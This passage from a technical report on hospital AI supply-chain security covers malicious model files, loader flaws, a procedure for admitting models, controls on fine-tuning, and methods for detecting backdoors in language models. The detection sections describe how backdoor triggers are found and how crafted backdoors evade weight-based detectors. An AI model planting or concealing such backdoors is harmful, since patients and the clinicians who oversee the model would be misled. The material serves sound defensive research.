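- Share of alarms that are real: 5 ÷ (5 + 2,263) ≈ 0.22%, or about 1 in 454

At 15 minutes per alarm, a specialist would spend about 566 hours, or 14 working weeks, on the harmless ones alone. Someone who has cleared 400 false alarms in a row is also unlikely to check the next one carefully.

This workload would fall on the hub. At the same rate, a hospital that downloads 20 GGUF models a year would get one false alarm every five years, which is manageable. If it instead downloaded 20 pickle models a year and PickleScan flagged 28.7% of them, it would get about six false alarms a year, and staff might start to dismiss the warnings.

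The odds that a single alarm is correct also depend on where the file came from. The calculation treats every repository as equally likely to be malicious, but an established developer's official repository is much safer than a week-old account offering an "uncensored" model. The true number of malicious models may also be higher than five, since Malspark counted only those its scan recognised.

Staff should not load a file that a scanner has flagged, but they also should not assume that its publisher is a criminal. The easiest response is usually to reject the file and get the same model in a safer format. If there isn't one, a specialist can look at the flagged function and ask the publisher what it is for. Rejecting a file wastes an hour or two if it was harmless, but a malicious file could give an intruder access to the hospital's network once loaded.

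A clean result isn't conclusive either. If a scanner catches 56% of malicious files, a clean scan cuts the risk by a little more than half. That is useful when the risk was already small, but it doesn't make an unknown publisher trustworthy.

Large totals of reported problems need the same care. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or nearly 4 models for every 100 repositories. Ali and Case confirmed about 4 malicious models in every 10,000 uploads. The two counts cover different periods, but most of Protect AI's reports were probably about code that could be dangerous but wasn't.

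### Flaws in the software that loads models

Users can normally block custom Python files by disabling the remote code setting. In 2026, researchers found ways around that setting in two of Hugging Face's libraries.

Transformers is the standard library for loading language models. In June, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in it that let a malicious settings file run code during a routine load, even if the user had refused to allow remote code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). Settings files are supposed to be plain data, so a careful user would have had no reason to distrust one. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x.

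The other library, diffusers, is mainly for models that generate images. Zafran Security found that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so it could load code that the check had not covered. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that Zafran told Hugging Face about the first two flaws on March 19 and that version 0.38.0 fixed them on May 1. One variant also worked on models already saved on the user's disk. Zafran reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face had acknowledged by late July.

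Hospitals also use smaller models, such as those that predict which patients will return within a month, and these often rely on other libraries. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, a library for saving such models. Each flaw let a model file run code despite settings or formats that the developers presented as secure. The researchers also found that an attacker could distribute files that exploited these flaws without alerting the hub's scanners.

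The Keras and Skops developers have fixed the flaws, but users can still trust a setting too much because of its name. When Digregorio and colleagues reported one of the Keras flaws, Google's security team advised, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name)" for that level of protection.

Even a hospital with a frozen model should therefore install these fixes quickly. It should then repeat a short set of clinical tests, since a new version of the library could change the model's output.

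### A procedure for admitting models

No single defence would have stopped all these incidents, so a hospital or vendor needs several. They work best as a fixed procedure that every model goes through after any signature check and before anyone uses it. The table shows which reported incidents each step would have prevented or limited.

| Step | Incidents it would have stopped or limited |
|---|---|
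| 1. Download to an isolated machine | Would have limited the harm from the fake Llama and Mistral models and from the library flaws |
| 2. Accept only formats without code | All 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's scan |
| 3. Refuse remote code | The fake Qwen2 and Mistral models |
| 4. Pin an exact revision | The late template changes in two of the models that Malspark found |
| 5. Scan with more than one tool | All five models that Malspark found, if one of the tools checks GGUF templates |
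| 6. Copy approved files to an internal registry | A diffusers flaw that depended on changes to the hub's copy during a download |
| 7. Let production servers load only from the registry | Any of these models that someone tried to load directly from the hub |

The isolated machine should hold no patient data and no passwords for other systems. It should be able to download from the hub but not upload, because the fake Llama and Mistral models sent stolen data back to Hugging Face. After the download, staff can disconnect the machine from the network for the remaining checks. A separate machine is safer than a container, which isolates a program but shares the host's operating system. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models later published a version that could break out of a container.

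Requiring a format without code excludes fewer models than it once did. Qin and colleagues found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The safetensors loader also rejects files with extra data after the weights, whereas programs that run GGUF models ignore that data, so a GGUF file can contain a hidden program and still work normally. This is another reason to download safetensors weights and convert them in-house.

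Refusing remote code is also fairly easy, since few of the repositories Siddiq and colleagues counted contain any. If a hospital needs a model that includes such code, such as DeepSeek-R1, and has no other software that can run it, a programmer should read all the Python files first. Approval should cover only the revision the programmer read.

A revision means the long identifier of one particular change to the repository. A name such as "main" does not fix the version, because it always points to the latest one. The two models with a hidden Windows program went online on November 22 and 24 with harmless templates, and the account's owner replaced the templates on November 26. A hospital that had pinned the first version would still have had the hidden program on its disk, but the model would not have produced text telling anyone to start it.

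The best combination of scanners depends on the file format. For GGUF files, Malspark has published gguf-radar, a free tool that checks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running anything. It can also rebuild a file without the hidden data. The weights stay the same, but the publisher's signature no longer matches, so a hospital would usually do better to reject the file than to use the rebuilt version. No independent test of the tool's accuracy is available yet.

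Going by Ali and Case's results for each format, Fickling and ModelAudit together caught all 41 malicious pickle models. But Fickling also flags nearly every harmless pickle file, so rejecting whatever either tool flags amounts to a ban on pickle, and it is simpler to ban the format outright.

A programmer should also read the chat template, which is usually short enough to understand in one sitting. ThreatRoundup recommends running the model with a separate, reviewed template instead of the one inside the file. The replacement must still use the markers the model was trained with.

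The internal registry is a server on the hospital's network that stores every approved model. The hospital should add the scan results and the approver's name to the source, revision and hashes it already records for each model. Few people should be able to add models, and the person who downloads a model should not be the one who approves it. Otherwise, an employee in a hurry could skip the procedure. The registry also lets the hospital keep working if the hub goes down or suffers another breach like July's.

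The production servers that doctors' software relies on should not be able to connect to public hubs. A written policy alone is weak protection, because many programs automatically download a model when someone types its name. The fake Qwen2 models were aimed at people who run models on their own GPU servers, a description that fits a hospital's technical staff well. If the network blocks the hub, a mistyped or impostor name only produces an error message.

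Files from vendors and contractors should go through the same procedure. In the discharge-summary case, the contractor's quantised model has never been on a public hub, so no hub scanner has examined it, and the hospital's own scan at handover E may be its first. The hospital should also rescan the registry whenever its scanners receive a major update, since the new version may detect attacks that the old one missed.

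## Controlling fine-tuning and testing the result

A vendor or hospital has little influence over how someone else trained a base model, but it controls its own fine-tuning. In the discharge-summary case, the vendor fine-tunes at step 3 and the hospital at step 4. Each decides which notes go into the training set, who can change them and which machine to train on, and each can test the result before anyone uses it.

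### Protecting the data and the training run

The table lists six controls in the order a hospital would apply them.

| Step | What it prevents or reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record where each training example came from | Examples that nobody can account for | Staff time and a privacy risk |
| 2. Restrict and log who can add or edit examples | Changes by people with no role in the project | Slower corrections |
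| 3. Freeze the dataset and hash it | Changes between review and training | A new version for every correction |
| 4. Have clinicians review a sample | Common errors and crude poisoning | Doctors' time |
| 5. Train in a controlled environment | A swapped base model, extra data or altered training code | A dedicated machine and someone to maintain it |
| 6. Sign the output with a record of inputs and settings | Confusion about what went into each version | Little, once staff have automated it |

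Most of these steps also appear in CISA's *AI Data Security*, joint guidance that American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued in May 2025. According to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, the agencies recommend keeping a cryptographically signed database of where data came from and using hashes to protect the data in storage and transport.

Each training example for a discharge-summary model pairs the notes from one hospital stay with the letter a doctor wrote about it. The record for each pair should give the source system, department, extraction date and every later change, such as the removal of names. If one department's letters turn out to be unreliable, staff can then find and remove all of them.

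This record creates a privacy problem, because anything that traces an example to its source can also trace it to a patient. A sensible compromise is to label each example with a random code and keep the table that links codes to patients on a separate system that very few people can access. The code should not be a hash of the patient's number, since anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Keeping the table separate makes investigations slower. A hospital may also have to delete a patient's data later, after which it can no longer reproduce the frozen dataset exactly.

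Deleting the fine-tuning data doesn't remove its influence from the model. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, warns that a model can leak information about its training data, including whether a particular person's record was in it. The hospital should therefore restrict access to the fine-tuned weights as well as to the data.

Restricting who can edit the data does less against an insider whose job is to contribute it. In a hypothetical case from Abtahi, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a radiology dataset of one million during routine contributions. Once somebody became suspicious, a log that contributors cannot edit would show who added the images, but it would not stop the insider from adding them. It also would not reveal false notes that someone typed into the patient record before the data was extracted.

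Freezing the training data before clinical review means that doctors read exactly what the model will learn from. The rarer the poisoned examples are, the more doctors need to read to find one. If 250 of a hospital's 5,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If 250 of the million images in Abtahi's dataset were poisoned, even a sample of 1,000 would have only a 22% chance.

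The doctors also need the original notes beside each letter to recognise a bad example, because a letter that omits a stopped medicine reads well by itself. At five minutes each, 300 examples take 25 hours. It makes sense to draw some at random and pick others deliberately, such as letters about insulin or blood thinners and any example edited after extraction.

The training machine should take the base model from the hospital's internal registry, check the hashes of both the model and the dataset, and have no internet connection during the run. A second person should read the training script, because a script can add data or change answers without modifying the frozen files.

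The signed record should include hashes of the base model, dataset and script, along with the software versions, training settings, hardware and the name of whoever started the run. Repeating a run from this record will often produce slightly different weights, since graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. A repeat can still show whether the original model behaves as expected given its recorded inputs. The hospital should also save its adapter before merging it, because some backdoor tests work only on a separate adapter.

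### Comparing the new model with older ones

Acceptance testing means trying a finished model on realistic cases before deciding whether to use it. The hospital should run at least three models on the same cases with the same generation settings: the vendor's model, the version now on the wards and the new quantised file.

Some cases should come from a random sample of recent hospital stays. Doctors should write others to cover dangerous situations, such as a penicillin allergy that appears only once in the notes. None of the cases should appear in the training data, and the people who train the model should not see them. Doctors who score the letters should not know which model wrote each one.

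Total scores can hide important changes. Suppose the old and new versions each make six serious errors in 300 letters, but only one letter is wrong in both. The new version has fixed five errors and introduced five others. A doctor should read the five new errors closely. If they all involve the same drug, the next step is to check every training example that mentions it.

The hospital can also check the letters against medical knowledge it already trusts. Most hospitals have software that warns about drug interactions and unusual doses, and a pharmacist can run the medicines in each letter through it. Like the knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues tested, this check can fail to catch omissions.

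General benchmarks are easy to add, but their value for detecting tampering is uncertain. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) built about 800 backdoored models and trained a clean counterpart for each configuration. The backdoored models' average scores on four common benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean models' scores. But scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that weakened refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the model's tone raised it. *ToxScreen* suggests using such shifts as a warning sign, but none of its backdoors concerned medicine, and a hospital would not normally have a clean counterpart to compare against.

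A hospital could make a clean control by fine-tuning the same starting model with the same settings on only the examples that clinicians have reviewed in full. Training an adapter makes this affordable, and experiments suggest it is worth doing. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found two results that looked like successful backdoor detections when they compared a model only with its base. Clean controls showed that fine-tuning without a backdoor produced the same signs.

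### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of letters contain a serious error. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* letters would be 0.99ⁿ. The hospital needs enough letters to push that chance down to 5%:

- 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So it needs 299 letters with no serious errors. With one error, it needs 473 letters in total to support the same claim, and with two it needs 628. It should choose the number beforehand, because adding letters until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

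Small tests support much weaker claims. In the studies of DeepSeek that Jiang and colleagues reviewed, the median test had 21 cases. A model that passes all 21 could still have an error rate of up to 13%. The same problem affects small groups within a large test. If only 12 of the 299 patients had stopped taking a blood thinner and all 12 of their letters were correct, the error rate for such patients could still be up to 22%.

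The calculation assumes that the tested letters are a random sample of those the model will write, and it doesn't cover inputs missing from the sample. A backdoor might respond to a phrase that appears in one note in 100,000, and a test of 299 notes has about a 0.3% chance of including it. Even if the model wrote a dangerous letter every time the phrase appeared, its overall error rate could be far below 1%, so the test result would be correct but a patient could still be harmed. If the phrase appears only when an attacker inserts it, even a very large sample of past notes won't contain it. Such a sample also won't cover a new drug or a department that joins after the test.

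### Three ways to look for a backdoor

Researchers have tried to find such hidden behaviour by searching for the trigger, reading the model's internal activity or comparing its weights with those of a clean model.

The most practical trigger search so far is a scanner from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner first gets the model to repeat pieces of its training data, using 510 generation settings, and collects the fragments that recur. It then adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's attention and output change as they would for a trigger. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. When a hospital scans a model trained on its own notes, the output may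 include text about real patients, so it needs the same protection as patient records.

Another search, by Hughes and colleagues, assumes that the defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for. They tried about 24,000 candidate strings on each model and ranked them by how often they produced that behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a search that needs no access to the weights. The search feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts to see whether the backdoor appears.

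Some methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a simple classifier on activations to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The classifier's training data did not include the trigger, but it can detect the backdoor only when the trigger appears in an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports that internal features distinguish prompts with a trigger from those without one, but the researchers in those experiments already knew the triggers.

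In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. A person then reads the prompts with the largest differences and looks for a theme.

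Comparing weights can work without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measured how strongly the difference acted on each token in the vocabulary. Khilar then compared each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models. This step is essential because even two unrelated clean models gave similar rankings. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated weight differences into lists of words and checked whether a word connected with the hidden behaviour came near the top.

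*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) both examine adapters alone, using statistics of the adapters' weights to distinguish poisoned ones from clean ones.

| Study | Access needed | Detection reported | False alarms reported | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Searching for triggers** | | | | |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
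| Hughes and colleagues | Weights and the behaviour of concern | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Many, with no single rate | 1 to 70 billion parameters |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Ability to send prompts | Trigger found in 2.16% of attempts | 2 of 1,185 attempts | Six open-weight models |
| **Reading internal activity** | | | | |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Activations during use | Ranking score (AUROC) above 99% | No separate rate | Models with known backdoors |
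| Haselhorst and colleagues | Activations and a public reference model | Ranking score of 0.40–0.85 for eight backdoored models, against 0.17–0.31 for random order | No rate | Mostly about 7 billion parameters |
| **Comparing weights** | | | | |
| Khilar | Weights, base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | Part of the trigger ranked first in 14 of 14 | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after rescaling | Two models under 1 billion parameters |
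| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights and base model | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate | One model with 4 billion parameters |
| *Weight space Detection* | Adapter and labelled examples | All poisoned adapters | None | Llama, Qwen and Gemma adapters |

### What the detection rates mean for a hospital

Microsoft's scanner is probably the best place for a hospital to start, since it needs only the files the hospital already has. Its results on Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the model in the discharge-summary case, were a little lower than the overall figure. It detected 10 of 12 backdoors with a fixed output and two of three that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the calculation above, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%.

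A medical backdoor would also differ from most of those in the test, which made the model repeat one fixed sentence. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other types of backdoor. The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model they trained themselves.

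Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find a backdoor without knowing what it does. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is impossible if the backdoor is well made. Every model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt asks for Spanish, so a search for any unusual change will produce many false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. But the scanner's final step has to measure a particular kind of change, and for the models that wrote insecure code it counted security flaws.

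The LessWrong post seems more accurate about subtle backdoors, but a hospital is in a better position than the post suggests because it can list the errors it fears most. It could measure the share of medicines in the notes that are missing from the letter, instead of counting security flaws. Nobody in these studies has tried this, so a hospital would first have to test the measure on models with known faults.

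The figures from Hughes and colleagues call for more caution, because the researchers had added the real trigger to their list of candidates, whereas a hospital would have to guess it. Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one test, 97% of random strings made a model label harmful requests as safe. A string that produces bad behaviour therefore does not prove that someone planted a trigger, although a hospital should not use such a fragile model anyway. Three searches that were more sophisticated, adjusting a prompt step by step to make the model misbehave, never recovered the planted trigger.

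The method from Haselhorst and colleagues could suit a hospital because it ranks ordinary prompts for a person to read, but those prompts have to include something close to the trigger. The team used 518 groups of ten prompts on general subjects, so a hospital would need to add a wide range of clinical notes.

The near-perfect results for comparing weights come mostly from small models. Khilar cites research in which a weight-based detector scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, where weight analysis was fast but became much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach in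 the programme's competitions, but it took far more computing power.

Weight comparison also requires the right base model. The hospital can compare its own adapter with those from earlier training runs, but to examine the vendor's fine-tuning, it needs the vendor to identify the exact base revision and supply full-precision weights.

### Why a clean result does not prove absence

Researchers usually test detectors on their own backdoors, often with short, fixed triggers. A real attacker could choose a different kind of backdoor or train the model to pass a known test. Khilar built such attacks against the weight comparison, and the detection rate fell to zero while the backdoor kept working. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that methods based on weights miss different attacks from methods based on activations or outputs. Using both kinds of method makes attacks harder, but no single method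 resisted both of the attacks they tried.

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even one with full access to the weights. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument that backdoors learned from poisoned data are different, because anything a model can learn from examples should leave traces that an auditor can recover. If so, detection of poisoned fine-tuning may improve a great deal, but a hospital can't assume that every attacker will use poisoned data.

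An alarm doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts from data no one has tampered with, such as associating cows with grass. A discharge-summary model might similarly learn that patients from one ward never take blood thinners. Either way, the hospital should keep the model out of clinical use until it knows what caused the alarm.

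Repairing the model is risky because, according to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Retraining from a base model and data that the hospital still trusts is safer. With a frozen dataset and a full record of the settings, staff can remove the suspect examples, repeat the run and run the same tests on the new model.

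## Writing a bill of materials for a fine-tuned model

To retrain a suspect model or investigate a bad one, a hospital needs to know everything that went into it. In the discharge-summary case, the vendor, the hospital and the contractor each know part of this. A bill of materials gives them a common format for recording what they know, which makes it much easier to combine.

### What an SBOM does for ordinary software

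A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including those nested inside other components. The current international baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies published on July 29, 2026. It defines 17 data fields. Nine describe the list itself, including its author, date and signature. The other eight give each component's name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm.

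The list is most useful when somebody finds a flaw in a component. After the 2026 flaw in the Transformers library, a hospital with an SBOM for every product could have found in minutes which ones used an affected version, instead of asking each vendor. CISA wants the lists to be complete enough that a hospital can also conclude it is safe from a flaw when the affected component is not listed.

An ordinary SBOM can leave out the model. Under the CISA guidance, SBOM authors may exclude files that aren't code, and model weights are just numbers. The vendor could supply a correct SBOM for the discharge-summary product that lists Python, llama.cpp and dozens of libraries but not the model that writes the letters.

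Listing the model file as one more component doesn't fully solve this, because a hospital needs to know where the weights came from as well as what the software needs to run. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs in order to operate. The merged discharge-summary model runs without the base model's files, so the base model isn't a dependency in that sense, but the merged model may have inherited a backdoor from it.

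### The G7 agencies' minimum elements

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, worked with the European Commission to publish a list of minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers in the discharge-summary case |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record, when and with which tool, plus the author's signature |
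| System | 9 | The whole product, including its components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, lineage, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | The clinical letters' contents, origin, hash and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the model |
| Security | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security policy and links to known vulnerabilities |
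| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, and operating figures such as uptime |

The last cluster doesn't cover clinical quality, such as how often the model leaves a medicine out of a letter. A hospital would have to add its own test results.

Four of the model entries matter most for tracing a fine-tuned model. The first is the hash, which may cover the weights, the model file or other related files. A vendor could follow the guidance by hashing only the weights, but that would leave the chat template unprotected. The hospital should ask for a hash of every file, or for the hash of the signed manifest that lists them all.

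The producer entry can list several companies, including those that did the original training and any later fine-tuning. This suits the discharge-summary model better than CISA's general rule of one producer per component. The G7 examples don't include companies that only quantise a model, but the contractor wrote the file that the wards use, so its name belongs in the record too.

A model's lineage is the set of earlier models it was fine-tuned or distilled from. It is arguably the most important entry for a fine-tuned model, but the G7 list gives it no element of its own and includes it in the model description, along with capabilities and limitations. If one vendor writes "based on Llama" there and another gives an exact revision, software can't search the two entries reliably. The relationship element in the metadata cluster is a better place for lineage, because it can show that one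 component is largely derived from another.

The training entry describes the kinds of training that produced the model, and can just be a link to a model card. It is much less detailed than a signed record of a training run, so a vendor that keeps such records should link to them here.

The G7 list's elements supplement those in an ordinary SBOM. CISA's July document applies to AI software but adds no AI-specific elements, and refers readers to the G7 list. Neither document creates a legal duty, though some laws, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, require an SBOM.

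### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list describes what to record but not how to write it in a file. Two formats that can hold this information are CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both originally described ordinary software and later added support for models and datasets.

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | A "pedigree" section that lists a model's ancestors and any known descendants | Labelled links between entries, such as "descendantOf" |
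| Datasets | A short note inside the model's entry, or a separate entry that the model's entry refers to | A separate entry, which a "trainedOn" link connects to the model |
| Hashes | One or more for each component, including single files | One or more for each entry, including single files |

For lineage, CycloneDX is a little easier to read because a model's ancestors appear inside its own entry. SPDX makes unusual connections easier to describe. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a test version that increases the link types from 59 to 76. The SPDX project warns that some features of that version may change before the final release, so vendors should use 3.0 for now.

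Either format can record the exact revision of a base model, but an author can leave it out. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* includes an example bill of materials for a model derived from Meta's Llama 3.2, whose entry for the Llama ancestor has no revision. A vendor who copied the example would repeat the mistake.

In the guide's medical example, a fictional company called ACME Health fine-tunes a public medical model on private patient data. The example describes the dataset in a short note that gives a name, the label "private" and an internal web address, but no hash. OWASP suggests short notes for private data in healthcare, though it prefers separate entries for most security purposes. A separate entry is better for the discharge-summary case, because several versions of the model may share one dataset.

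SPDX's *Dataset* requires a licence link for every dataset. This makes sense for public data but is awkward for a hospital's own records, which nobody has licensed in the usual way. Whoever writes the bill of materials would have to state that no licence applies or that the licence is unknown.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) finds a counterpart in CycloneDX 1.6 for a list of hashes covering all of a model's files, but no clear one in SPDX 3.0. This slightly understates what SPDX can do, since it lets you list each file separately with its own hash. The paper finds no counterpart in either format for the signature on a model's files, so the hospital should store that signature beside the bill of materials and link the two.

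Completing the bill of materials properly matters more than which format it uses. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used, machine-readable format, so a hospital can take whichever one its vendor already produces.

### A record for the discharge-summary model

The table shows a shortened record in plain language, with invented names and hashes. The vendor writes the first three parts, and the hospital adds the rest.

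| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | | |
| Name and revision | Example-8B, revision 4be1c7d2 | Vendor |
| Producer | Example AI | Vendor |
| Hash of weights | 91f0a3c5 | Vendor |
| Training data and earlier models | Unknown | Only the original developer |
| **Vendor's model** | | |
| Name and version | DischargeDraft 2.1 | Vendor |
| Ancestor | Example-8B, revision 4be1c7d2 | Vendor |
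| Hashes | Weights 7c1e09ab, chat template 2fa6d13e | Vendor |
| Training | Full fine-tuning, signed record 5d90e7c1 | Vendor |
| **Vendor's clinical dataset** | | |
| Contents | 40,000 pairs of notes and letters, names removed | Vendor, but privacy law limits the detail |
| Source hospitals | Withheld | Vendor, but privacy law limits the detail |
| Hash | c4571d8e | Vendor |
| **Hospital's adapter** | | |
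| Ancestor | DischargeDraft 2.1, weights 7c1e09ab | Hospital |
| Hash | 3e88b1f4 | Hospital |
| Clinical dataset | 5,000 pairs, hash 08f3e6b2, departments withheld | Hospital, but privacy law limits the detail |
| **Quantised copy** | | |
| Ancestor | Merged weights d20c5a97, from DischargeDraft 2.1 and the adapter | Hospital |
| Producer and method | Contractor, 4-bit GGUF, conversion settings attached | Contractor |
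| Hash | 6ab94e10 | Hospital or contractor |

The vendor can fill in most of the base model's entry from the hub and a hash of its own download, but it relies on the developer to disclose what the model was trained on. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. It recommends keeping those fields anyway and marking them as known unknowns.

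CISA separates information the author doesn't know from information the author is withholding. The sample record needs both labels. Asking the vendor again about an "unknown" entry won't help the hospital, but if the entry is "withheld", the vendor has the answer and could perhaps share it under a confidentiality agreement.

Some details about the letters can still identify patients after names are removed. The G7 elements for datasets include statistics such as the range of values. In a small hospital, the top of the age range may describe a single patient, and a department's name combined with a rare diagnosis may identify someone. The hospital can keep a detailed record for its own investigations and send outsiders a shorter one. The hash of a large dataset is much safer to share, since nobody could guess the full contents of thousands of letters to find a match.

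Distilled models need an extra entry for the teacher model. The record for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B should list R1 as well as Llama, or a search for systems connected with R1 would miss it.

### How complete records are in practice

Several tools can write a bill of materials automatically. The best evidence on their output comes from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which ran OWASP's generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator collects what it can from each model's page and files, writes a CycloneDX record and scores the record's completeness out of 100.

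The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The table shows how often some of the fields had an entry.

| Field | Share of records with an entry |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

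The average makes the records look better than they are, because a fifth of the available points are for required fields that every generated record has, such as the format's name and the record's serial number. Even the worst record scored 46.6. The model-card category, which covers datasets, limitations and other facts specific to AI, was only 19.51% complete on average.

The generator probably caused some of the gaps. Several fields, including intended use and training information, were empty in all 97,940 records, although many popular models have cards that describe both. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. So the study measures what one tool can extract from public pages, which is less than the publishers have written.

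The published results also omit a model's ancestors and the hashes of its files, both of which a hospital needs to trace the model. Quantised copies of well-known models were common among the 269 top scorers. Liu and Tsai found that such copies lack the details needed to repeat the conversion, so a high completeness score is weak evidence of a file's origins.

There are fewer tools for SPDX, but the number is growing. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) describes tools that follow the SPDX 3.0 standard as scarce and presents one. The tool works with MLflow, which many teams use to manage training runs, and uses language models to help fill in the record. A person should check those entries, since a language model can give a plausible answer where the correct one is "unknown". In October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, which extracts information from model files in formats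 including PyTorch and safetensors.

A tool that generates a bill of materials from a finished model can only collect what someone documented, so it can't discover that a vendor used the wrong dataset. *AIBoMGen* (2026) takes a more promising approach. According to Erfan and colleagues, it writes and signs the record during training, including hashes of the data and details of the computing environment. The vendor and the hospital could do the same for their own training runs, but nobody can do it for a base model that already exists.

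There is little evidence about how widely AI bills of materials are used. Friedman and Leiserson found several companies that sell them, and they know of more than one major contractor that claims to write them for internal use. But they describe practical use as at an early stage, and they give no figures for hospitals or medical vendors.

### Why few vendors write them

Friedman and Leiserson blame the slow progress on a standoff between buyers and vendors. Buyers don't know exactly what to request, so vendors have little reason to collect the information, and toolmakers don't know what to build. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so he has a stake in the idea, but the explanation is convincing. Unless buyers agree on what to request, a vendor with 50 hospital customers could face 50 different questionnaires.

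They think the G7 list doesn't solve this, because a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum. They also find some of its elements, such as the description of security controls, too open-ended to compare between companies. The criticism seems fair for a buyer who wants to automate checks. It matters less to a hospital with one vendor and one model, because staff can read a free-text answer and ask a follow-up question.

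They propose starting instead with a shorter list of 21 fields, with separate entries for a model's supplier, original developer and lineage. Their model legislation would give a government official 540 days to settle the final list with industry and other groups. It would allow another 180 days to add the list to the rules for government contracts. At that pace, the requirement would take nearly two years to reach new contracts.

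In the meantime, they propose requiring vendors to know what is in their own products, whatever format they use to record it. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of the third-party components in a company's custom software. A hospital could put a similar clause in its next contract. The clause should cover models and datasets as well as code, and require the vendor to assess quickly whether a newly reported problem affects the product.

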